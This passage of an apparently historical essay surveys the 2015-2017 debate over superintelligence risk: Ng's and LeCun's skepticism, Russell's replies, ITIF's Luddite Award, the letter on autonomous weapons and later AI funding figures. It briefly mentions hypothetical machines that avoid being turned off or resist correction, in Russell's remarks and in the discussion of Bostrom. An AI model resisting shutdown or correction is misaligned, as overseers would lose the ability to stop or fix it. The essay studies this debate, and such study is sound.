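Ng made the best-known case for waiting in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that first ran on the news site Fusion. He said that working to stop AI from turning evil would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might have colonies, pollution and people dying of it hundreds of years from now, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". In a later answer on Quora, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

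His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Nothing in existing software leads to a machine that turns on people, and human-level AI will need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".
2. Those ideas may be hundreds or thousands of years away.
3. Researchers do not know how to do useful work on the safety of a machine so remote.
4. They should therefore spend their time on problems they can do something about.

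Ng supported the first step with an example from translation. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn very differently. He told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that deep learning was very good at one thing, learning to turn a given input into a given output, such as a picture into a caption, but that learning concepts was going to be hard.

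This was good evidence that something was missing in 2015, but poor evidence of how long it would take to find. Ng gave no separate argument for his figure of hundreds of years. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in forty years, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer said he had not answered the question.

Russell later replied to the Mars comparison in the IEEE Spectrum article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start working on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it.

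His point can be written as a rule. If a danger is *T* years away and preparing for it takes *P* years, work has to begin within *T* − *P* years. With *T* at 500 and *P* at 50, Ng could safely put off the work for 450 years. But nobody knew either number for superintelligence. Suppose that preparation would take thirty years, and that there is a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within thirty years. Then there is a 10 percent chance that any delay is too long. Someone can think Ng is probably right about the date and still want to start now, if the harm would greatly outweigh the effort of preparing.

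Each comparison favors the view of the person who chose it. Astronomers can see an asteroid and calculate its path, but nobody had detected superintelligence on its way. Overpopulation builds up slowly and visibly, so colonists on Mars would have time to respond, whereas an intelligence explosion might not give people that time. Also, nobody was working to overcrowd Mars in 2015, while investors were funding Vicarious to pursue human-level AI.

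Russell's reply does not answer the third step of Ng's argument, because a long preparation is no use if nobody knows how to prepare. Some of Bostrom's sympathizers noticed this. In the thread about Ng's interview, one commenter thought Ng's remark that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into it. Another listed the usual subjects of dispute, such as how soon AI would come and whether intelligence and goals are independent, and noted that none of them addressed Ng's objection that he saw no fruitful open problem.

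Alexander took up this point in a follow-up post on Slate Star Codex, where he set out the case for early research in five steps. The first three are that people will eventually build human-level AI, that much more capable machines will follow, and that human survival will then depend on those machines' goals. The fourth is that useful research is possible now, and the fifth is that waiting is therefore unwise. Ng could have accepted the first three, with a very long timetable, and rejected the fourth.

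The January research document was the best answer available, since it listed problems that researchers could start on. One of them, teaching machines what people want, built on Ng's own work with Russell. But if human-level AI needed different algorithms, as Ng believed, safety methods for the programs of 2015 might be useless when it came. A method for inspecting one kind of neural network, for example, may not work on its successor. The worry applies less to Russell's King Midas problem, which arises with any machine that pursues an objective. Ng had good reason to doubt that the research would be useful, but not enough to call it pointless.

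His timetable has held up less well. In March 2017 he was still speaking of hundreds or thousands of years, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). LeCun, also a skeptic, allowed for a much shorter wait. Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun called an "AI Apocalypse" extremely unlikely and any risk of one at least a few decades away. By April 2024 Bengio thought superhuman AI could arrive within two decades "or even the next few years", University Affairs reported. If Bengio is right, a field that waited from 2015 to 2024 would have used up about a third of the time before superhuman AI on his longer estimate, and most of it on his shorter one.

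### From exaggerated claims to an AI winter

LeCun gave the fullest account of the hype complaint in February 2015, when Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The writer Nicholas Carr reprinted part of the conversation in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*. LeCun told Gomes that the description of deep learning he liked least was "It works just like the brain", because deep learning was very far from what the brain does and the comparison gave it an "aura of magic". Ng made the same point to Garling that month, saying that a real neuron is a complex machine that nobody fully understands, while a "neuron" in a network is a very simple mathematical function.

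LeCun thought such descriptions were dangerous because of what had followed from them in the past. With the part played by the people who pay for research filled in, the process runs like this:

1. Someone describes a method as more than it is.
2. Other people repeat the description and start to claim results that the method can't produce.
3. Investors and governments pay for research in the expectation of those results.
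4. Researchers fail to deliver them.
5. The backers lose faith and withdraw, and an AI winter begins.

He had described the same cycle a year earlier to Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*. He compared researchers who find a new technique to drivers who think they are on an open highway when fog is hiding a brick wall ahead. Many clever people had fallen for this, he said, and each new wave in AI had led to "unbounded optimism, irrational hype, and a backlash". He listed five such waves and thought deep learning might be the next. In a 2013 post that Alexander's article reproduces, he had written that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades".

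Both figures are higher than the usual count of two AI winters, so LeCun probably also counted times when a single method went out of fashion. He had worked on neural networks, one of the methods on his list, through their unpopular years. He also told Piatetsky that none of the abandoned methods had failed completely, because each left behind useful tools.

LeCun's main example of someone spreading hype was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist then at Google who had written a bestselling book on the singularity. LeCun told Gomes that Kurzweil had sold many books with his rosy view of the future but, as far as LeCun could tell, had contributed nothing to the science of AI. One of Carr's readers found this harsh because Kurzweil had pioneered machines that read print aloud to blind people.

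LeCun also had a mathematical objection to the singularity. A quantity *x* that grows at the rate *rx*, where *r* is a constant, follows an exponential curve and climbs forever. If it grows at the rate *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is an upper limit, it follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at *K*. While *x* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the two curves look almost identical, so people in the middle of rapid progress can't tell from the curve alone which one they are on. LeCun thought futurists tended to ignore whatever would slow progress down.

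This objection applies to Bostrom's fourth step as well as to Kurzweil, because such a limit is one way recalcitrance could rise. But the equation does not fix the value of the limit, *K*, so progress could level off far above human intelligence. LeCun himself expected machines that would eventually "rival humans in intelligence".

### Whether a warning can be hype

LeCun told Gomes that hype came from people who were "either dishonest or self-deluded", and he complained of "wild claims of future success". He put Musk in a different group, with Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose jobs required them to prepare for the long run and who would inevitably ask themselves about the singularity and ethics.

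Other writers were less careful. An article in Slate, which Alexander quoted and partly praised, argued that Musk's talk of demons might hinder cooperation between scientists and policymakers. It then cited LeCun's 2013 post and warned that research budgets suffer when AI fails to live up to expectations from science fiction. LeCun had described that process, but it does not apply to warnings. Backers have reason to feel cheated if they pay for a translating machine and do not get one, but not if a predicted disaster fails to happen.

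An exaggerated warning would have to do its damage in another way. Frightened voters might demand restrictions, officials might impose them on harmless work, and universities or companies might avoid a field with a sinister reputation. A Washington think tank soon argued that alarmists were putting research funding at risk. This could happen, but the history of broken promises that LeCun cited is no evidence for it, and the closest precedent he offered suggests otherwise. Biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in public and set up ethics panels, and genetic engineering still came into wide use. The first practical effect of Musk's warnings on AI research budgets was a ten-million-dollar increase.

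A warning can still add to ordinary hype, since a machine has to be powerful to be dangerous. Readers who believed that superintelligence was close might have feared AI companies or bought shares in them. LeCun apparently meant something like this when he said in his talk that the public overestimated the risk. The objection is fair when applied to headlines about killer robots and to Hawking's confident sentence about machines that redesign themselves, but it has little force against Bostrom, who gave no near date for superintelligence.

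LeCun's definition fits promises much better than warnings, and people on both sides of the dispute made promises. Musk had told Nvidia's audience to expect self-driving cars within a few years. George (2016), in *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all*, complained of media hype while predicting that superintelligent machines could address climate change and cure diseases. A few years later, The Next Web reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus blamed a possible new AI winter partly on optimists and singled out Ng for promising imminent automation that was "out of step with reality". The winter that LeCun and Marcus feared for deep learning has not come.

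### Killer robots and truck drivers

Ng also objected that the warnings drew attention away from unemployment. He told Garling by email that self-driving vehicles might affect the jobs of 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States. He wanted leaders in government and business to talk seriously about this, and called the hype about "evil killer robots" an "unnecessary distraction". In the Fusion interview he said that smart machines might displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm laborers.

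Ng's argument works only if job losses are the more urgent problem and talk of superintelligence takes attention away from them. He gave reasons only for the first claim. The warnings themselves are some evidence against the second, since Hawking's May article, Gates's Reddit answer and the January research document all covered the economic effects of AI. Some of Musk's money also went to research on those effects. Newspaper editors may have preferred stories about killer robots to stories about truck drivers losing their jobs, but that would make Ng's complaint mainly one about what editors chose to cover.

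The skeptics also disagreed about jobs. The Future of Life Institute reported that Ng called unemployment "the biggest challenge" at the December 2015 debate. LeCun was less worried, and answered that the world had recovered from the massive job losses that earlier technologies caused.

By 2017 Ng had gone further, saying that people used hype about evil AI to "whitewash" the problem of lost jobs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This accusation about motives would need evidence that someone was stirring up fear of superintelligence to hide layoffs. A milder version of the argument has lasted. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published an article arguing that AI "doesn't require superintelligence to pose important policy challenges", with disinformation and inequality as examples. That is a good reason to work on those problems, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence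 would be dangerous.

Ng has since turned against alarm about jobs as well. In May 2026, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk, he called the story of a coming "jobpocalypse" wrong and harmful, and argued that technology had never reduced the total number of jobs. In that story, AI leaves millions of people without work. Ng had not predicted anything so extreme in 2015, but his criticism was close to what he had said about killer robots.

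## The 2015 Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, made the bluntest prediction that frightening talk about AI would make the field lose its funding. ITIF has operated since 2006 as a nonprofit funded by corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. In July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* listed about sixty donors that had given more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. The list does not cover 2015, when ITIF nominated a group that included the founders of Microsoft and SpaceX for its Luddite Award.

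### The debate of June 30, 2015

Six months before the nominations, ITIF held a public debate on superintelligence in Washington. In its announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF mentioned the concerns of Musk and Gates and that year's films about digital villains, then asked, "But is the sky really falling?" Three of the five speakers were professors who worked on AI or robotics: Russell, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. The others were Nate Soares, the new head of MIRI, and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president.

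Soares thought AI could be catastrophic for humanity if people handled it badly. According to InsideSources, he said even a five percent chance of human extinction would be a very big deal. But he told the audience his message was not "doom" and that he was not asking anyone to stop. He complained that researchers put thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year into making machines more capable, and very little time into making them conform to human goals.

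Russell said that AI would threaten humanity only if people made it a threat, and that far too little work was going into preventing this. He worried that powerful machines might learn to avoid being turned off. He also expected it to be hard to give machines the right goals, partly because people disagree about values. He compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, where the harm becomes irreversible past a certain point.

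Veloso was more doubtful that such machines were coming. Researchers could make a computer very good at one task, such as chess, but she did not expect them to combine language, planning and the other abilities in a single system. She thought the benefits of most technologies outweighed their risks, and pointed out that even a hair dryer poses some danger. Unlike the machine in Russell's example, however, a faulty hair dryer does limited harm, and its makers can fix the next model. Veloso still wanted more money for research on building protections into future AI, and the next day the Future of Life Institute announced one of Musk's grants for her work.

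Arkin wanted people outside the field to have a say. "We are an arrogant crew," he said of AI researchers and roboticists. He told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that researchers applying for National Science Foundation grants should have to explain the social implications of their work. He hoped that writing these explanations would make researchers think about where their work was heading. He did not want an ethics panel to review the explanations.

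Atkinson said AI would relieve poverty and cure diseases, and that the country should double or triple its research. He argued that talk of an apocalypse pushed in "the exact opposite direction". He supported spending on safety, but he accused some of the other panelists of Luddism and rebuked them all for past statements that he thought suggested to policymakers and the media that "we could all die". Soares conceded part of the complaint about the media, saying it was hard for him to appear in an article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

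In *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, McQuinn (2015) summarized the debate for ITIF. The panelists' estimates of how long machines might take to reach superhuman intelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years. They generally agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed, without unintended consequences, and Atkinson agreed that this work should already be happening.

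Atkinson therefore differed from the rest of the panel mainly over what to tell the public. He objected to the effects of the warnings, but that objection didn't show they were false. If Soares's five percent was realistic, telling people about the danger would be worth losing some research money. If the danger was negligible, the warnings would put that money at risk for no benefit. Atkinson therefore had to show that the danger was remote before he could show that talking about it was irresponsible.

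### Ten nominees and an online poll

The award was named after Ned Ludd, the reputed leader of English workers who smashed mechanized looms in the early nineteenth century. In *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, Price (2015) reported that ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". In the introduction to its 2015 list, ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites had replaced their sledgehammers with something much more powerful, "bad ideas".

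ITIF had made its first nominations for 2014. The winners were Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015). The 2014 nominees also included media and pundits who claimed that robots were killing jobs. ITIF evidently objected to that kind of alarm as well, whereas Andrew Ng had wanted people to worry less about superintelligence and more about jobs.

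On December 21, 2015, ITIF announced ten nominees and opened an online poll. The first entry was for "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". The accompanying report added Gates. The second entry was for people who wanted a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Most of the others had little to do with AI. They included states that limited automatic license plate readers, governments that protected taxi drivers from car-sharing services, a paper industry campaign against electronic labels, and a group that opposed genetically modified food. That same day, Musk's company SpaceX landed a rocket after launching it into space. The Conversation's *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015) called this "an odd juxtaposition".

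After about a month of voting, ITIF announced on January 19, 2016 that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote. In ITIF's statement, Atkinson said he did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite, but that they had given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe, but he said remarks about summoning the demon took the field "two steps back".

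The vote is very weak evidence of what anyone thought about superintelligence. Anyone could take part, and ITIF's announcement doesn't give the number of votes. With ten entries, 27 percent is well above an even share, but most votes went to other entries. Voters were also comparing Musk and Hawking with red light camera bans and rules about driver's licenses, in wording that ITIF had chosen. The trade magazine Control Global headlined its account *Scientists rank the 10 most overhyped AI nightmare scenarios*, although scientists had not ranked anything and most of the ten entries were not about AI.

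The winning entry also fits ITIF's definition of a Luddite poorly. Musk had asked for some regulatory oversight, but he was paying for AI research, and Gates had asked only that people be concerned. The campaigners against killer robots fit the definition better, because they wanted to keep a new technology from being introduced.

### Atkinson's argument against the alarmists

Atkinson wrote in the report that "paranoia about evil machines" had been part of popular culture for more than 200 years. He presented Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a reflection of the same fear. In his summary, AI would advance until its goals became incompatible with people's, so "superintelligent machines will seek to enslave or exterminate us".

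Bostrom, by contrast, had described a machine that would harm people only as a side effect and would have no obvious use for slaves. Its goals would be wrong from the beginning, rather than becoming incompatible with human ones as it improved. If goals went wrong only in very advanced machines, engineers could wait and watch for the change, but on Bostrom's account they have to get the goals right at the start.

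Atkinson also argued that it was too early to worry about Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, becoming self-aware. He allowed that people could debate whether machines would ever develop "full autonomy", but he had no doubt that it was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade". He said that anyone who expected devices like IBM's question-answering system Watson or the Nest thermostat, which learns its owner's habits, to take over the world misunderstood AI.

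Bostrom agreed that existing systems were narrow. The limits of a thermostat in 2015 were poor evidence of what other machines would do in 2040, the median date for human-level AI in the surveys he cited. Atkinson's confidence is also odd because ITIF's own panel had given estimates ranging from 5 to 150 years that summer. A century was a reasonable guess within that range, but the panel had clearly debated it.

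His prediction about funding can be set out in four steps:

1. Famous people tell the public that AI could destroy humanity.
2. Voters and officials become afraid of AI research.
3. Legislators stop supporting it, because nobody in office would like to go down in history as the sponsor of humanity's destroyer.
4. The money dries up, except for research on how to control AI "rather than enable" it.

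Atkinson cautiously predicted that a continued campaign "could potentially" dry up funding. To support this, he needed a case in which fear, rather than a broken promise, had deprived a field of money, and the quoted parts of his report offer none from AI. The campaign against genetically modified food, also on his list, would have been a better precedent, because that technology did meet public resistance.

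The fourth step is hard to reconcile with Atkinson's support for safety funding in June. In December he described research on control as the part of the budget that would remain after legislators stopped funding the useful part.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

The killer robots entry was partly a response to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had released on July 28, 2015. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. This would include a small armed helicopter that searches for people of a certain description, but not a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone, because a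 person chooses their targets.

The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare or costly materials, so every large military power could mass-produce them. They warned that if one power went ahead, others would almost inevitably follow, and the weapons would eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the owner's side, but thought it would also make going to war easier. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

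Atkinson answered that robots would strengthen an army and put fewer of its soldiers at risk. He thought programmers might be able to restrict the weapons to known enemy combatants, which could even reduce civilian deaths. Gizmodo Australia found this hard to believe and pointed out that the enemy would eventually build its own version.

The letter is about people using obedient machines to kill and does not mention superintelligence, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that did harm although its owners meant well. A researcher could consistently support the ban and dismiss Bostrom's fear, and several well-known researchers did something close to that. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. Hinton, Bengio, Norvig and Selman also signed, according to Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots AI powered killer robots could be impossible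 to turn off*. LeCun and Etzioni, whom reporters often quoted against Musk, therefore belonged to a group that ITIF had nominated for the same award.

According to Stop Killer Robots, the Future of Life Institute counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among the first 20,171 people to sign the weapons letter. This is better evidence about the profession than the totals for the January letter, because the institute counted researchers separately. However, it shows their opinion on weapons, not on superintelligence.

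The signatories also worried about a public backlash against AI, writing that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons. Atkinson shared the fear that the public might reject AI, but he thought the cause would be warnings about AI rather than its use to kill people.

Reporters mixed up the two nominations. Bolton (2016), in The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, connected the prize to the July letter and wrongly said that the letter warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators. He also wrote that ITIF had not named Musk and Hawking directly, though its list of nominees had. Blum, in Inverse's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, likewise put Musk among the alarmists because he had signed a letter in July. Gizmodo Australia instead traced the first nomination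 to the January letter, and wrongly described that letter's mild text as a warning about an apocalyptic threat. Even Communications of the ACM (2015), a magazine for computing professionals, counted Musk and Hawking among the "AI and robotics researchers" who had signed in July.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell and Tegmark, both involved with the Future of Life Institute, replied three days after the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They divided ITIF's case into three claims.

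They took the first claim to be that people who promoted beneficial AI were Luddites and "AI detractors". They replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed this agenda in the two open letters. Alan Turing, the father of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had seen that superhuman machines could cause problems. If these two were Luddites along with Gates and Musk, they wrote, "the word has lost its meaning". The goal was to continue AI research while ensuring that it stayed beneficial.

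This argument defends the research agenda well, but it defends Musk less well. Etzioni had signed both letters and still accused Musk of attacking the field with religious imagery. The signatures show that many researchers wanted safe AI and a ban on autonomous weapons, but few of them had endorsed Musk's talk of demons. Atkinson, arguing the other side, had made the same mistake when he treated Bostrom's argument and the remarks of Musk, Hawking and Gates as one campaign.

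The second claim was that an arms race in autonomous weapons was nothing to worry about and that a ban would harm AI and national security. Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences had continued to flourish, and President Nixon had said that the biological ban would not harm American security. They also accused Atkinson of implying that researchers should hide risks to humanity to avoid losing money. Atkinson had not said this outright, but it is hard to see what else he wanted from researchers who believed the danger was real.

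The third claim was that long-term AI safety work was unnecessary and might reduce funding. Russell and Tegmark thought ITIF had offered no argument for this, only a misleading summary of Bostrom and a "red herring" about self-awareness. They especially objected to treating the date as beyond debate, since scientific questions are debatable by definition and AI researchers had given survey answers ranging from "never" to fairly soon. They also repeated the case for starting this work early.

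Russell and Tegmark then reversed Atkinson's argument about money. If researchers neglected safety, they argued, an accident could damage public confidence and slow AI down, so safety research would protect funding. Their example was the "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse in stock prices. The argument is plausible, but they had no more evidence for it than Atkinson had for his, because no accident had yet set back the whole field.

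Their best evidence was that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years when the debate intensified. Musk had just responded to his fears about AI by helping to launch OpenAI, a nonprofit research company, with a commitment of $1 billion. Conn (2015), in *Pentagon Seeks $12-$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, added $15 million for the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a large Pentagon request, though the Pentagon's figure also covered war games and other technologies.

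### What happened to the money

Two years of growth were not enough to settle a prediction about a continuing campaign, but ten more years of figures are now available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks worldwide corporate investment in AI, defined as the sum of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings.

| Year | Global corporate investment in AI, billions of US dollars |
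|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.43 |
| 2016 | 33.82 |
| 2017 | 53.72 |
| 2018 | 79.62 |
| 2019 | 103.27 |
| 2020 | 221.87 |
| 2021 | 360.73 |
| 2022 | 253.25 |
| 2023 | 201.00 |
| 2024 | 253.02 |
| 2025 | 581.69 |

The total grew almost 23-fold in ten years, an average of about 37 percent a year. It fell only in 2022 and 2023, by 44 percent altogether. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but investment had begun to fall the year before, and it rose again after the letter. The figures include the price of acquired companies, so they do not measure research spending. They are still enough to reject the fear that private investment would disappear.

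Atkinson's remark about legislators was a prediction about public money. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research in the United States, has reported a consolidated figure for nondefense AI research only since the 2020 budget, so 2015 has no comparable figure. The government requested $1.5 billion for 2021, about a third more than Congress had provided the year before, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. Agencies spent $3.12 billion in 2023, Congress provided $2.98 billion for 2024, and the government requested $3.32 billion for 2025.

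The latest official figure, from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), is a request of $2.8 billion for 2026. That is about 15 percent below the previous request, though the two documents may not count AI research in the same way. Fear of AI probably does not explain the drop. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that in the same budget the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 55.8 percent while holding AI funding at the previous year's level. The request for 2027 again spared AI from major cuts, according to Government Executive (2026). Legislators and officials have had many chances to treat AI as an embarrassment, but they have protected it better than most of science.

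Some of the earlier growth may reflect changes in labeling. Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, noticed that the number of federal programs described as AI had grown sharply within a year, and wondered whether agencies were inflating the total to improve their chances of funding. If they were, "AI" had become a label that attracted public money, which it had not done after the second AI winter. Even so, SCSP (2024) complained that federal AI research fell far short of the $32 billion that a national commission had recommended three years earlier. The nondefense total for 2024 was less than a tenth of that amount.

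These numbers cannot show how much people would have invested if Musk, Hawking and Gates had said nothing. Atkinson could argue that public research would have grown faster without their warnings, but funding did not dry up as he had warned it might.

His worry about restriction, as distinct from funding, looks less far-fetched than it did in 2016. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill came more than ten years after the warnings, and AI had changed a great deal by then, so it is hard to attribute to Musk's warning about summoning a demon. ITIF opposed the bill in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), in which Daniel Castro, who had opened the 2015 debate and was now ITIF's president, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would hand China an advantage.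 He described many of the most dire risks as "speculative" but did not repeat the claim that such machines were a century away, and he wanted safety research to continue alongside development.

### Reactions to the award

ITIF's announcement of the winner quotes only Atkinson, and the reports on the award by Price, Bolton and The Kurzweil Library quote no AI researcher who endorsed it. Many researchers shared parts of Atkinson's view, including his doubts about the timetable and his dislike of sensational headlines. But they could agree that superintelligence was remote without supporting the award, and LeCun and Etzioni would have had an obvious reason to stay away from it after signing the July letter. The award is evidence of how one policy group used the complaint about hype, but not of how common that complaint was among machine learning researchers.

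Some of the critics sympathized with ITIF's complaint. Inverse's *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual Luddite Award* said that AI was nowhere near causing an apocalypse and that open letters could feed public fear. But it favored discussing the risks early, and said that calling someone a Luddite got in the way.

The longest criticism appeared on the Ubiquity blog of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. Lewis Perelman, a writer and editor but not an AI researcher, had first published it on Medium in February 2016. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* compared ITIF's prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave from 1975 to 1988 to government projects he considered wasteful, many of them research projects. Critics had long accused the Golden Fleece Awards of discouraging innovation,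 and Perelman cited Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, who thought the fear of public ridicule had made researchers less willing to take risks.

Perelman also objected to the assumption that all innovation is good. The original Luddites had smashed machines that did threaten their jobs, and he asked whether supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons were Luddites too. He had no patience with exaggerated fears about vaccines or genetically modified food, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors behind those fears. He thought it at least plausible that AI could get out of human control.

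Perelman suggested that ITIF might be mocking technology companies' political opponents to please the companies, which he said provided most of its money. He gave no figures for the funding, and Musk and Gates were unlikely opponents of the technology industry. He thought the awards had attracted little attention so far. If they became popular, he expected somebody to retaliate with "Frankenstein Awards" for enthusiasts who ignored the monsters they might create.

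## What researchers wrote and answered in surveys, 2015 to 2017

Anyone could vote in ITIF's poll, and reporters chose which researchers to quote, so neither the poll nor the quotes are a good guide to opinion in the field. Fuller evidence comes from longer pieces AI researchers wrote about superintelligence in 2015 and 2016, and from four surveys that asked them about future machines.

### Two AAAI presidents reply

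On January 26, 2015, two days before Gates answered questions on Reddit, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) replied to the "several luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Horvitz a former president. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, discussed three risks that needed work: programming errors, cyberattacks, and machines that follow instructions too literally. Dietterich and Horvitz also wrote, "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact."

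They immediately added that a great deal of work remained on the risks of relying on AI, but the line about science fiction was easier to quote. One forum user posted an excerpt that stopped mid-paragraph, and removed the title after another reader complained that it was misleading. The Irish Times' *Where artificial intelligence currently stands* praised the two men for treating risks "in realistic terms", and named programming errors, cyberattacks and automation that nobody can override. In March, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported Dietterich's views. The headline alone could have led readers to think that Dietterich, the head of AAAI, opposed Musk, but in the article he welcomed Musk's ten million dollars as support for important safety work.

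The two men published a longer version in October as *Rise of Concerns About AI* in Communications of the ACM. They dropped the line about science fiction and expanded the three risks to five. They also lowered the speed of their hypothetical self-driving car, which is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, from 300 miles an hour in the January version to 125.

In this version they attributed the fears about human survival to "prominent people, mostly from outside of computer science". That was accurate, but their footnote cited only Bostrom's book and misspelled his name. Musk, Hawking and Gates had not made Bostrom's argument, and a reader who followed the footnote would have found none of their statements. The press had also failed to distinguish between the four men's views.

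Their objection to an intelligence explosion comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Suppose a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps to solve. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If designing better machines means solving problems like this, each generation needs vastly more computing power for a small gain, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

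Dietterich and Horvitz offered this as a judgment, granting that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply. They also granted that machines designing themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies". Exponential growth often arises in the hardest cases, while people and programs get by with approximate answers to easier ones. Dietterich had written on Edge that progress comes from finding shortcuts around such growth, and that few computer scientists thought the shortcuts had run out. The objection weakens the fourth step of Bostrom's argument but doesn't show that machines would stop improving at human level.

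Michael Littman, one of the experts Naam later quoted, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same objection that January. He called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). The complexity objection doesn't justify that conclusion, because a machine might do great harm without an intelligence explosion. In October, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that a system controlling large weapons, or devices for making biologically active molecules, could be especially dangerous without careful human oversight, and that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

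Most of their article is about the five nearer risks. Four of these are programming errors, cyberattacks, the effects of automation on jobs and wealth, and accidents that happen when control passes suddenly between a person and a machine, as when an inattentive pilot takes over from an autopilot. They named the fifth after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, and used the speeding car as their example. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence "are variations on this theme", because in all of them people have failed to instruct the machine correctly.

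This is the same as Russell's King Midas problem, so the two AAAI presidents accepted the part of Bostrom's argument that Musk, Hawking and Gates had left out. They thought the problem was old and that researchers could make progress on it. They wrote that a machine should work out what people intend and "ask for directions" when it is unsure. They did not discuss whether greater intelligence would make a mistake harder to correct. An engineer can stop a speeding car and rewrite its instructions, but the machine Bostrom described would resist both.

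They nevertheless asked computer scientists to keep investigating a loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk "to be very small and far in the future". If the research found a significant risk, the field would have to adopt safety practices against it. ACM made a video to go with the article, and in the transcript published by Communications of the ACM, the narrator says that the two men "dismiss" the fear of a sudden explosion in intelligence. This matches what Dietterich says in the video, that there is "no reason to expect" a threshold, but it leaves out their request for research. Dietterich also says that for years people had told AI researchers their work was ridiculous and would never succeed, and suddenly they were hearing that computers were getting too smart.

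### Reviews of the book

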